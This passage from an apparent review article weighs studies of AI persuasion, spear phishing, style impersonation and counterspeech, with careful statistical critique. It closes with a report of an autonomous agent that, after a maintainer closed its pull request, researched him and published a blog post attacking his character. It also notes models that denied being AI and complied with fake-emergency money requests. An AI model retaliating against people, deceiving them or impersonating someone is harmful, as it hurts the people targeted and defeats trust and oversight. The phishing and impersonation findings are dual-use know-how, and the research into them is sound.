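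If message length does matter, it would affect a model posing as a person, which would have to write short messages at a human pace to be believable. A stranger who sends Ruth 294 words within a second of her reply doesn't seem much like a neighbour. That restriction eliminated the model's lead over the coached debaters, so the model would have more reason to use what it knew about Ruth to make each sentence more persuasive.

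## Experiments that gave the model a person's real posts

Most people in the experiments so far described themselves to the researchers by filling in a questionnaire or explaining an opinion. A stranger who found Ruth on the town forum would have to work from two years of her ordinary posts about potholes, radios and the council.

Few researchers have given a model a person's real posts, and none of their experiments made the full comparison needed to show how much the posts help. So far there is little evidence that someone's posts make an argument more persuasive to them. The evidence that posts help is stronger for phishing, where the sender needs a click and doesn't have to change anyone's mind.

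### Replies on r/ChangeMyView

The University of Zurich experiment resembled ordinary persuasion more than a survey does, because its participants had posted opinions they wanted to argue about and didn't know anyone was studying them. A delta, which a poster awards to a comment that changed their view, is also stronger evidence of persuasion than a rating on a questionnaire.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers' accounts replied to 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly chose one of three kinds of reply for each post. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic replies and the personalized ones, which drew on the five traits inferred from each author's history. A version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on past comments that earned deltas wrote the "community aligned" replies.

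*Can AI Change Your View?* compares the results with those of people who had commented on the forum at least 30 times in the previous year. It counts them as experts if they had also earned at least 30 deltas before that.

| Replies | Earned a delta | Percentile among regular commenters | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 99th | 98th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 98th | 96th |
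| Community aligned | 9.0% | 88th | 75th |
| All human comments | 2.7% | – | – |

The researchers discarded posts that later disappeared, which left 478. If the three groups were about equal in size, the personalized replies earned roughly 29 deltas and the generic ones 27. With so few deltas, the 1.2-point difference could easily be chance, and the difference between the percentiles comes from the same two deltas.

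The models that wrote the replies saw the traits but none of the earlier posts, so the experiment tested much the same thing as the political experiments that took people's age and party from a questionnaire. In both cases, giving the model such a list added little. The posts themselves could still help, as the better summaries in Park and colleagues' work helped predict deltas.

The generic replies were also hard to beat because the models had read the author's explanation of the view they were arguing against. For each post, the models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. A sender who wrote to someone unprompted, without a recent statement of that person's opinion, might gain more from that person's past posts.

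More than half of the posts disappeared after the researchers had replied to them, and discarding these posts makes the comparison with human commenters less reliable. People who leave a post up are probably more engaged, and so more likely to award a delta to anyone. The human figure also includes hasty comments, while each model reply was the best of 16 drafts. None of this would favour the personalized replies over the generic ones, unless one kind of reply made people more likely to delete their posts.

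Training a model on successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive. The community-aligned replies earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in rates runs from about 0.5 to 15 percentage points, again assuming groups of equal size. The researchers had hoped the training would teach the model the forum's style and unwritten rules, but perhaps it learned the style without learning why some arguments work there.

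### Consent and the fate of the Zurich experiment

The people whose posting histories the Zurich researchers used had not agreed to take part. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after the experiment ended. *Can AI Change Your View?* states that the university's ethics committee approved the study and that a researcher read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. It also reports that no user suggested the accounts were using AI, and presents this as a warning that bots could easily blend into a community.

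The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. They reported that the accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment morally and legally wrong and said the company would make formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a warning and promised stricter reviews of such studies, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

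The invented identities are a scientific problem as well as an ethical one. If an invented rape survivor's account changes someone's mind about how courts should treat rape, that person has responded to a deception. A delta earned that way is evidence of manipulation rather than of a good argument. The published results don't separate replies that used a false biography from the rest, so we can't tell how much of the models' lead over human commenters came from lying about who was speaking.

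Realistic studies of this subject are difficult to run with consent, because people who know that a researcher has read their posts and is about to try to persuade them may well read the message differently. Some of the other researchers who used real posts or public profiles never sent the messages to the people concerned. Others told them afterwards or warned them in general terms beforehand.

### Past comments in the prompt

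In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) studied counterspeech, which means replies that challenge a hateful or abusive comment and try to make the discussion more civil. They gave a model people's actual comments, but nobody sent its output to those people.

The researchers took 128 abusive comments from five Reddit forums about US politics and had Llama-2-13B, a small model from 2023, answer each one in 36 set-ups. Some prompts included ten of the commenter's earlier comments from anywhere on Reddit, and others included a summary of the commenter's writing style and interests based on twenty earlier comments. Some set-ups added the one or two messages before the abusive comment in the thread. Many used versions of the model that the researchers had trained further on Reddit conversations or on examples of counterspeech.

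This produced 4,608 replies, too many for people to rate, so the researchers scored all the set-ups automatically, using measures such as how many words the replies shared with the comments they answered. They then chose seven set-ups whose replies people would rate. One was the baseline, in which the original model saw only the abusive comment. The other six were the highest and lowest scorers in each of three groups: set-ups that adapted to the forum or the conversation, set-ups that used the person's history, and set-ups that did both.

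On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 2,444 people rated 20 typical replies from each set-up, with each person seeing some of them. They saw only the abusive comment and the reply, while another 2,353 people also saw the previous message and a summary of the person who wrote the comment. Everyone judged, on a five-point scale, whether the reply would persuade that person to return to the discussion civilly.

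In the first group, when the original model had both the conversation and the ten past comments, raters found its replies more suitable as counterspeech than the baseline's and more likely to persuade the commenter. With the conversation alone, it scored only slightly above the baseline. In the second group, however, the version with the conversation alone had a statistically significant advantage in persuading the commenter, and most of the other improvements could have been chance.

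The past comments may therefore have added nothing to what the conversation already supplied. Cima and colleagues compared each set-up with the baseline but not with the others, and a significant result for one set-up but not another doesn't establish that the two differ. The replies that used past comments were also longer, averaging 74 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 59 for those that used the conversation alone and 56 for the baseline. Some raters may simply have preferred longer replies.

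Raters saw two set-ups that used past comments without the conversation, and both scored worse than the baseline on everything except sounding human. But both used a model with further training, which seems to have caused the low scores. When the original model had the conversation and the ten comments, it always wrote something recognizable as a moderator stepping in. A trained version with the same material failed to do so for 116 of the 128 comments. It tended to write short, ordinary replies, as if it had joined the argument, and about 9% of its replies were themselves abusive. The community-aligned model in the Zurich experiment may have had a milder form of this problem.

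Nobody rated the original model with past comments alone, or any set-up with a summary. The automatic scores were a poor way to choose which set-ups people would rate, because they mostly disagreed with people's ratings. The two set-ups that people liked best were included only because they had the lowest automatic scores of their type. Some of the 29 set-ups that people never saw might have done even better. Those with summaries look less promising, though, because the original model's replies broke off early more than half the time when it was given a summary.

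It's also unclear how much the model used the history. In one reply that Cima and colleagues reproduce, the model answered an insult to Christianity by saying that all beliefs deserve respect and inviting constructive dialogue. It had ten of the person's earlier comments, but it could have written the same reply to anyone. Across all 128 replies, giving the model the conversation and the past comments increased the overlap with the person's earlier wording only from 0.138 to 0.153, on a scale from 0 to 1. A newer model would probably find more to use, so this is weak evidence about what a person's history could add in late 2026.

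The ratings are doubtful too. Cima and colleagues measured how much raters agreed using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the question about persuading the commenter, it was 0.002, so one person's opinion of a reply was almost no guide to another's. Small average differences can still show up with thousands of raters. The researchers suggest that people may want different things from counterspeech, which would be a reason to tailor it. Many raters may also have been guessing, since they had to predict how an angry stranger would react.

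*Contextualized Counterspeech* (Cima and Cresci, 2024), an earlier report on the project, concluded that contextualized replies could significantly outperform generic ones without any loss in other qualities. But the 2026 version reports that personalization helps only in some set-ups and that several made the replies worse.

### Hate speech on X

In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) replied to people who had posted hate speech on X, formerly Twitter, and tracked what those people did next. In June and July 2024, they randomly assigned users to receive one of four kinds of reply or none, and analysed data from 2,664 users. Llama 3 70B wrote the tailored replies. It was given only the user's hateful post, so the experiment tests the value of a single post rather than a posting history.

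Half of the replies appealed to empathy, and half warned the user about the consequences of posting such things. The generic replies came from a small set that people wrote in advance, modelled on counterspeech from earlier research. Two weeks later, the researchers checked whether users had deleted the post and how hateful and toxic (rude or aggressive) their later posts were.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Increase in toxicity |
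|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.1 | 3.4% |
| Generic, empathy | 3.9% | 9.2 | 3.0% |
| Tailored, empathy | 3.7% | 8.2 | 9.7% |
| Generic, warning | 7.7% | 8.0 | 1.9% |
| Tailored, warning | 5.2% | 9.2 | 4.5% |

The generic warning was the only reply that clearly helped. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers estimate that it prevented about one hateful post per person over two weeks (p = .022). People who received a tailored warning wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than those who received the generic one (p = .032). Tailored appeals to empathy raised toxicity by 2.8 percentage points compared with generic ones (p = .048).

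The evidence that tailoring backfired is fairly weak. Bär and colleagues made six comparisons between tailored and generic replies, and only the two suggesting that it backfired were statistically significant. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. The result for warnings was also no longer significant (p = .107) when the analysis allowed subscribers to X's paid service to respond differently. People who received a tailored appeal to empathy wrote fewer hateful posts than those who received a generic one, though that could also be chance. The safer conclusion is that the tailored replies did no better than a handful of prepared texts.

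Tailoring may not have been responsible even for that. People wrote the generic replies and a model wrote the tailored ones, so users may have been reacting to the model's style. Bär and colleagues suggest that some users recognized the replies as AI and resented receiving empathy from a machine. Generic replies written by Llama 3 would have helped to separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of AI authorship.

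The warnings were the closest these experiments came to intimidation. One kind of generic warning was that hateful posts could damage users' personal and professional reputation. Having a person's posts did not help the model write a more effective warning. This result is weak evidence about blackmail, because the model did not have the person's employer or real name, and the warnings were not meant to frighten anyone with those details.

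Bär and colleagues had approval from an ethics board at LMU Munich. They did not ask for consent in advance, on the grounds that X's terms of service tell users to expect replies. They told participants about the experiment afterwards and let them withdraw their data, which 15 did.

### Phishing from a public footprint

Phishing is manipulation by definition, because it tries to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient. This is easier than political persuasion, because the recipient only has to find the message plausible for a few seconds. A detail about someone's work might make it plausible enough, even if that detail would never change their mind about anything.

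*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails but didn't know the study was about phishing. For two of the four groups, GPT-4o searched the web for public information about each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the emails. The click rate was 54% when the system worked alone, 56% when a human could correct its work, and 12% in the control group. A journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same rates.

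The gap between 12% and 54% is weak evidence about the effect of tailoring, because the control email was ordinary spam that the researchers had taken from their own inboxes and edited. It differed from the model's emails in subject, quality and author. The fourth group provides a better comparison. Everyone in it received the same email, which a human expert had written to suit students and researchers in general, and 54% clicked. That email did as well as emails written for each person, but with only about 25 people in each group, the true difference between the two approaches could be nearly 30 points in either direction.

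When the researchers asked people why they had trusted the email, about 40% of those who answered in the two AI groups mentioned that it was personal to them, compared with about 20% in the expert's group. But the expert's email got just as many clicks, so people's explanations may not reflect why they clicked.

Most of the information in that trial came from personal and workplace websites and social media profiles. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes emails that models based on people's public social media posts and images, which is closer to using a person's own writing. People rated these emails above real phishing emails on eight measures. But the real emails came from a database of attacks, so this comparison, too, doesn't separate the benefit of tailoring from the benefit of having a model write the email.

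### A trial with a generic email

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) included generic emails and far more people. The researchers sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its security training. Staff could not opt out, but they knew that training emails would come at some point, and the researchers recorded clicks anonymously.

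In the main result, the click rate was 10.0% for tailored emails and 3.7% for a generic email, all written by a model. The first figure is a share of emails sent and the second is a share of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the first figure is 10.4%. Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost tripled the click rate.

Much of that difference comes from who received which email. Nearly half of the staff had no public information linked to their address, so the researchers could send them only generic emails. These people were about 85% of the recipients of the model's generic email, and only 3.2% of them clicked. Some may rarely have used their accounts.

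The researchers also sent the generic email to some staff who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison. Of these staff, 18 out of 264 (6.8%) clicked, compared with 330 out of 3,177 (10.4%) of those who received tailored emails. On this comparison, tailoring raised the click rate by 3.6 points, or about half, rather than tripling it. By the kind of test the researchers used elsewhere, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

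The comparison has other weaknesses. GPT-4o wrote the generic email, while a version of Phi-4, a much smaller model, wrote the tailored ones, so the difference in results doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring. Tailoring by a stronger model might have produced a larger gain. The study also tested only one generic email written by a model, an invitation to a survey about communication at the university, and one with a more tempting subject could have done as well as the tailored ones.

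Czybik and colleagues divided staff into three groups by the length of the profile a model had compiled about them, and found that more information did not lead to more clicks.

| Length of profile | Clicked in tailored email | Clicked in generic email | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.7% | 7.6% | 5.1 pp |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 4.8 pp |
| Long | 6.3% | 5.6% | 0.7 pp |

The generic figures rest on only five to seven clicks each, so the differences are rough. But the drop in clicks on tailored emails among people with long profiles is much too large to be chance. Czybik and colleagues found that the emails to these people matched their profiles less closely, as if the model had failed to pick out the important details. That may explain the drop, though these people may also have been more careful with email. If the first explanation is right, a small model might write Ruth a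 better message from three well-chosen posts than from two years of them.

A senior researcher using the same sources got more than twice the model's click rate. The researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 randomly chosen employees, five reading about them and two writing, and 24 of the 99 people whose emails arrived clicked. This suggests that public information can help a skilled writer a good deal, and that the model made poor use of much of it. But one expert's results with 99 people may not be typical. The trial also didn't test how well the same expert would have done with a good generic email. The only generic email written by a human was a familiar password scam like those in earlier training, and 4.9% of staff with public information clicked on it.

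This trial used information from web pages about people, such as staff directories and professional biographies, not from anything like a posting history. The tailored emails were about conferences, collaborations and similar university business. The results may show that an email about someone's job gets more clicks than one about a staff survey, but they can't show whether drawing on the person's own words makes an email more effective.

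### Details that fit and details that don't

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) used the same model throughout and varied only how much personal information it was given. They asked 180 American workers for details about their jobs, and GPT-4o used these to write eight phishing emails to each person. Two emails used only the workplace. The others added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a colleague and a shared project. The participants knew all the emails were fake, and said how convincing each one was and what they would do with it.

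Emails that used the workplace alone were rated 56.6 out of 100 for convincingness, and those that used all the details were rated 64.3. The share of responses in which people said they would click rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, and only the emails with all the details had a clear advantage on this measure. When people rejected the link, they chose to report the email as phishing 28% of the time, down from 37%, and more often chose just to delete it.

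This is the cleanest evidence of a gain in any of the phishing studies, but it comes from what people said they would do with an email they knew was fake. The participants had also supplied the details about themselves, so those details were true. Even the least tailored emails named the person's employer, so the gain over a fully generic email could be larger.

The model still made mistakes because it had to guess details it hadn't been given. When participants explained their highest and lowest ratings, about a third of their remarks on personal details were negative. One person whose email mentioned lesson plans replied, "I don't do lesson plans". Another email described an events team that the recipient didn't have. The model made these errors even though it was working from a short, accurate description that the person had just written. Ruth's posts would give it much more to use, but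 some are two years old and could be out of date if, for example, she has sold the radio.

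## How well models imitate an individual's writing style

A sender might copy Ruth's writing style to pass as her in an email to her sister, or to win over Ruth herself. Researchers have tested impersonation many times, mostly by checking whether it fools software. There is much less evidence on whether imitating people's own style persuades them.

### Scoring an imitation

Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, traditionally relied on counting features such as small grammatical words. Many newer methods use a neural network that turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its developers train it on texts by known authors until texts by the same person get similar vectors. The cosine distance between two vectors a and b shows how far apart their directions are:

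cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in a and b. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. A distance of 0 means the vectors point the same way.

Authorship verification, which means deciding whether two texts have the same author, also needs a threshold. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, set theirs using Amazon reviews by 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, compared with 0.371 for two reviews by different people. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair, so the researchers treated any pair closer than that as the work of one author.

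Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the method. Suppose Ruth's old posts have the vector (4, 3), a new post of hers has (7, 24), and a model's imitation has (1, 7). For the new post, a · b is 4 × 7 + 3 × 24 = 100 and the lengths are 5 and 25, so the distance is 1 − 100/125 = 0.20. For the imitation, a · b is 25 and the lengths are 5 and about 7.07, so the distance is about 0.29. The software accepts the real post and rejects the imitation, even though the imitation is closer to Ruth's writing than a typical stranger's post would be.

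The software also misjudges some honest writing. If the distances follow bell curves, roughly one human pair in nine would fall on the wrong side of the threshold, based on Gupta and Ishihara's figures.

### Six models and 100 reviewers

Gupta and Ishihara then asked six models, all available in January 2026, to imitate 100 of the reviewers. For each imitation, the model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in total, and wrote a new one about a different kind of product. The researchers used a simple prompt, in which they only asked for the person's style, and a detailed one, in which they named aspects of style and forbade copying. With two sets of examples per person and two prompts, each model wrote 400 reviews.

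| Model | Average distance, simple prompt | Average distance, detailed prompt | Accepted as the same author, simple prompt | Accepted, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 3% | 0% |

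Imitations by four of the six models were further from the person being imitated (at least 0.45) than two reviews by different people were from each other (0.37 on average). The imitations seem to have kept each model's own style. A program that looked only at words and word pairs correctly identified the writer of a review, either a person or one of the six models, 87% of the time. Typography may explain part of that accuracy, since the program's most useful words include "I've", "it's" and "don't" twice each, presumably once with a straight apostrophe and once with a curly one.

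Imitation should also have been easier here than usual, because the researchers chose the 100 people whose own reviews varied least, with an average distance of only 0.131 between reviews by the same person. They dropped anyone with a pair of reviews that would have failed the test.

Gemini 3 Pro, the apparent exception, got much of its lead by copying. With the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched sentences in the examples. The detailed prompt prohibited copying, but its reviews still contained 690. The other models had between 1 and 47. Gemini copied the sentence "And THAT is all that matters to me", and in another sentence it changed only "fitbit" to "the developers".

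Some repetition is part of a person's style. When Gupta and Ishihara compared each reviewer's first three reviews with the other three, they found 58 exact matches. Most of the models reused fewer of a person's phrases than the person did, but Gemini reused far more, which the researchers regard as copying rather than imitation. An impersonator might not care about the difference, since Ruth's sister could even find a familiar phrase reassuring. But Ruth is much more likely to recognize her own sentences, so copying would be a poor way to write to her in her own style.

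People who wrote consistently were easier to imitate. The correlation between how much a person's reviews varied and how far the imitations were from them was .66 for Gemini, .51 for Claude and between .38 and .45 for the GPT models and Grok. For DeepSeek it was weaker and not statistically significant. Geometry could explain some of this, because any text will be further on average from scattered points than from tightly clustered ones with the same centre. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. If Ruth complains about potholes in the same style she uses to write about old radios, that consistency would probably help an imitator more than any distinctive habit in her writing.

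### Why other tests disagree

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher success rates for some kinds of writing. The researchers tested how well six models could imitate 400 everyday writers. Each time, a model read five texts by one person and a summary of a sixth, then wrote its own version of the sixth. Verification software compared that version with the original. The researchers also had some models work from the summary alone. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

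| Type of text | Accepted, with five examples | Accepted, with no examples | Gain from the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95.3% | 93.1% | 2.1 pp |
| Emails | 96.2% | 85.0% | 11.1 pp |
| Reddit posts | 63.7% | 56.7% | 7.0 pp |
| Blog posts | 19.4% | 8.2% | 11.2 pp |

The 96% for emails overstates how well models imitate a person, because GPT-4o reached 85% without seeing any of that person's writing. The test software was probably responding to the subject and type of text, since every version followed a summary of the original. Wang and colleagues conclude that models imitate style adequately in news and email but poorly in blogs and forums. On this test, though, examples of the person's writing helped as much with blogs as with emails. Another test, in which software listed the five most likely authors, supports their view a little better. There, the examples added 31 points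 for emails, 22 for blogs, 8 for Reddit and 3 for news.

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* (2026) shows how easily information about the original can leak into such a test. The researchers had Qwen 3 32B imitate 50 bloggers from neutral summaries of each post's content. Using a post's first sentence instead of a summary inflated the baseline scores by 28 points. With five examples and a neutral summary, 31% of the imitations counted as the same author's work. On a separate measure of similarity, Qwen's posts resembled the target's writing less than different bloggers' posts resembled each other, whichever method was used. Gupta and Ishihara found the same with most of their models.

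In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite one person's text in the style of many others, so that the subject matter could not help the imitation. The texts were work emails, text messages and tweets. Six verification methods then calculated a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the named person wrote the text than if somebody else did. The great majority of scores favoured somebody else, most strongly for tweets and least strongly for emails.

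More elaborate prompting made no consistent difference. A one-sentence request did about as well as a procedure in which GPT-4o wrote several plans and drafts and voted on them.

Some of the methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected real writing by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this to GPT-4o varying its words too much. People tend to reuse words and phrases, but the imitations had a richer vocabulary and less repetition than the writing they were supposed to match. The software may therefore have been detecting signs of machine writing more than differences from the imitated person's style. One weakness of the study is that every imitation of a given type began from the same text. For tweets and text messages, that text was a string of unrelated messages, which might have been awkward to rewrite.

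The most successful result comes from some of the weakest models. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used small downloadable models to rewrite fan fiction in the styles of five prolific authors. They report a success rate of 78% for the best single author, but the average was 50% for Mistral-7B and 55% for the larger Mixtral. The texts were only about 250 words long, and a single verification program scored them.

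The rewriting counted as a success when the program had correctly attributed a pair of texts to different authors beforehand and wrongly attributed them to one author afterwards. Almost any rewriting will change the score, so it would help to know how many of these pairs the program would have misattributed if the model had only paraphrased them. One of the published examples suggests that the writing could be odd. In it, a plain sentence about a character knocked down by someone's wings became a first-person outburst beginning "Holy crap".

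The type of text explains some of the conflict between these studies, because emails were harder to judge than tweets with several methods. The strength of the model explains little of it, since Mistral-7B did better than GPT-5.2. Alperin and colleagues used a more elaborate method, which first worked out an author's style and then applied it, but Zeng and Nini got no better results from elaborate prompting.

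The measured success of an imitation probably depends most on the software used to verify authorship. Wang and colleagues' software accepted 85% of emails as the person's own even when the model that wrote them had never read the person's writing. In Zeng and Nini's study, one method firmly rejected imitations for which another gave inconclusive results. A fair comparison of the studies would require running all the imitations through the same programs, along with versions written without any attempt at imitation.

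### Training a model on one person's writing

All of those models learned a person's style from examples in the prompt, except for one of Alperin and colleagues' systems. Training a model on the person's writing seems to capture much more of their style. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, each on books by one of eight novelists, such as Jane Austen or Mark Twain. They measured how well each model predicted the words of a book that wasn't in its training data. The model trained on that author's other books always predicted them best.

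The researchers repeated the test with parts of the text hidden. When the models saw only content words, such as nouns and verbs, they reliably learned the styles of six of the eight authors. With only function words, such as "the" and "of", they learned five, and with only the grammatical category of each word, three. Style seems to be spread across an author's vocabulary and function words, which may be why listing a few stylistic habits in a prompt helps so little.

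Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that training worked where prompting failed, though they tested how well models imitate authors rather than how well they predict Austen. Expert readers preferred a human writer's imitation of a famous author to a prompted model's about 71% of the time. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted models' imitations and 3% of the trained models'. The trained models improved partly because they used fewer clichés and other signs of AI writing.

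These figures compare the model with other imitators, not with the real author, so they don't show that anyone would have mistaken the text for a new work by Margaret Atwood. A famous novelist also leaves far more polished prose to imitate than Ruth does. But the models trained on longer bodies of work did no better than the rest, so an imitator may not need a whole career's writing.

### Readers who know the author

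An imitation that fails a forensic test may still fool the person who receives it. Zeng and Nini describe the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. Forensic linguists later found that he and Debbie used them for different grammatical purposes.

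In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, college-educated readers with no special training had no clear preference on style between imitations by prompted models and those by human writers, although a detector could identify nearly all the prompted ones as AI. The readers also barely agreed with each other, which suggests that many couldn't tell the difference. When the model had been trained on the author's work, they chose its version about 80% of the time. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) similarly reports that training a model on an author's work almost eliminated the gap between expert and lay judgements of style.

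None of these readers knew the authors personally. The most important test for impersonation is whether a model can fool people who know the person it imitates. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 114 people chat by text for three minutes with either someone they knew or a model posing as that person, and then guess which it was. The models imitated 12 people, replied at each person's typing speed, and could look up facts from the person's past messages. Some had a sample of the person's chats in the prompt, while others were versions of the small Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers had trained on the person's replies.

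| Conversation partner | Taken for the real person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a sample of chats | 5% |
| o1, with a sample of chats | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a sample of chats | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 500 replies | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 4,000 replies | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the full history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

People recognized their real acquaintance only 71% of the time, so the best model's 44% should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. If half of the conversations had been with the real person and half with the best model, people would have been right about 63% of the time, not much better than chance. With GPT-4o instead, they would have been right about 83% of the time. GPT-4o's replies were too polished and enthusiastic, even when the facts were right.

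Sounding like the person helped more than knowing facts about them. The fully trained Llama passed 42% of the time without access to past messages and 44% with it. The facts made conversations about personal subjects, such as a favourite holiday, seem more human. But they slightly hurt conversations about things like pineapple on pizza, perhaps because the model kept bringing up irrelevant memories.

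Being close to someone didn't do much to keep people from being fooled by imitations of that person's writing. Friends and siblings had trouble if they rarely texted the person. For example, Ruth's sister might know her better than anyone and still be a poor judge of her emails if they always talk on the phone.

Asking whether the other party was an AI didn't work, since the models denied it. Questions about the latest news or the person's surroundings usually exposed them. Models that can search the web would now answer questions about the news better, but questions about surroundings could still work, such as Ruth's sister asking what she had just put in the oven.

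The test could underestimate or overestimate how many people the models would fool in a real fraud. The participants knew they might be talking to a machine, and most were computer science students in their early twenties with some experience of AI. Somebody who gets an ordinary message from a friend has no reason to be suspicious, so the models might fool more people outside the laboratory. But the best model had learned from private conversations that everyone involved had agreed to share. A stranger who has only Ruth's forum posts doesn't know how she writes to her sister, and people often write quite differently in public.

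Shi and colleagues also report that every model they tested eventually complied with requests to pose as the imitated person in a made-up emergency to get money. A forged post in Ruth's style could also shame her by making her neighbours think she had written something cruel. Verification software might help clear her name, but its error rate makes it weak evidence on its own.

### Writing to people in their own style

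When people talk, they tend to pick up each other's words and manner. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of persuasion by chatbots, cites two accounts of this, the interactive alignment model and Communication Accommodation Theory. Both describe how speakers move towards or away from each other's language. Psychologists call the resulting similarity language style matching. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) cites research in which this matching predicted whether relationships began and whether they lasted.

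That gives a sender only a weak reason to copy Ruth's style. People may come to sound alike because they already like each other, rather than the other way around. The similarity also develops over a conversation. A stranger whose first email already sounds exactly like Ruth hasn't adapted to her in that way, and she could find the email eerie.

The evidence from models is indirect. *I understand your perspective* (2026) compared arguments written by models with human arguments that had changed somebody's opinion. The two sets differed in how they conveyed knowledge and similarity, which earlier research had linked to successful persuasion. Crowdworkers found the models' arguments more agreeable and consistently preferred them. But the models weren't imitating each crowdworker's own writing, and the crowdworkers' preference doesn't show that the arguments persuaded them.

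No study seems to have directly tested whether a model persuades people better by writing in their own style. The imitation studies measured resemblance or deception, not attitude change. In the Zurich experiment on Reddit, replies from a model trained to sound like the forum did worse than generic ones, but that model wasn't imitating individuals.

A direct test would change only the style of an argument. Some people would read it in their own style, some in another participant's style and some in the model's usual style. Everyone would state their views before and after reading. The version in another participant's style is needed because people may like any text that sounds less like a machine.

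The researchers would also have to check that the model had matched the style. Most of the models in Gupta and Ishihara's study were further from their targets' style than a random reviewer would have been. If a model that bad at imitation failed to persuade anyone, the experiment wouldn't show whether matching a person's style helps persuade them. A model trained on each participant's writing would be a better choice, as long as it didn't repeat that person's own sentences.

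Keeping the argument the same could be difficult, because Ruth writes short, dry posts, and a faithful imitation would fit perhaps one reason to close the high street to cars. A model that copied her style would lose some of the advantage it gets in conversation from giving a lot of information.

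## Threats, extortion and influence attempts seen outside the laboratory

The experiments described so far measured opinions, clicks, donations and ratings, and no participant received a real threat. Most of the evidence about intimidation with language models therefore comes from incidents. In the best documented one, a program used the public record of a man's work to attack him.

### An attack on a software maintainer

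Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to make a small change to speed up some of the project's code. An AI agent ran the account through OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use a computer and online accounts with little supervision. Shambaugh closed the request because the maintainers had reserved that task for human contributors. Within about two hours, the agent had published a 1,100-word blog post attacking his character and linked to it from the closed request.

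*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's own record of the episode, describes what went into the attack and includes "Research is weaponizable" among the lessons learned. The agent searched Shambaugh's contributions and found at least seven accepted changes of the same type as its own, including one that made code 25% faster. Its rejected change had cut a running time by 36%. The agent used this comparison to accuse him of hypocrisy, and attributed the rejection to ego and insecurity. It also looked for personal information about him, but based its main accusation on his code.

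The motive the agent attributed to Shambaugh was invented. In his follow-up posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that he had found the possible improvement himself, and had spent longer writing it up and testing it than the change itself would have taken. He did this to give new programmers an easy first task, which would be wasted on a program. The maintainers later decided that the improvement depended too much on the machine running it, so they would have turned it down from anybody. He also reports that the agent's posts contained obvious factual errors.

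Models in the inference studies were similarly good at inferring facts and poor at inferring motives. A wrong guess about Shambaugh's motives is a problem for someone trying to persuade him, because he knows why he closed the request. It matters less to someone trying to shame him, who only has to convince strangers who don't know his reasons.

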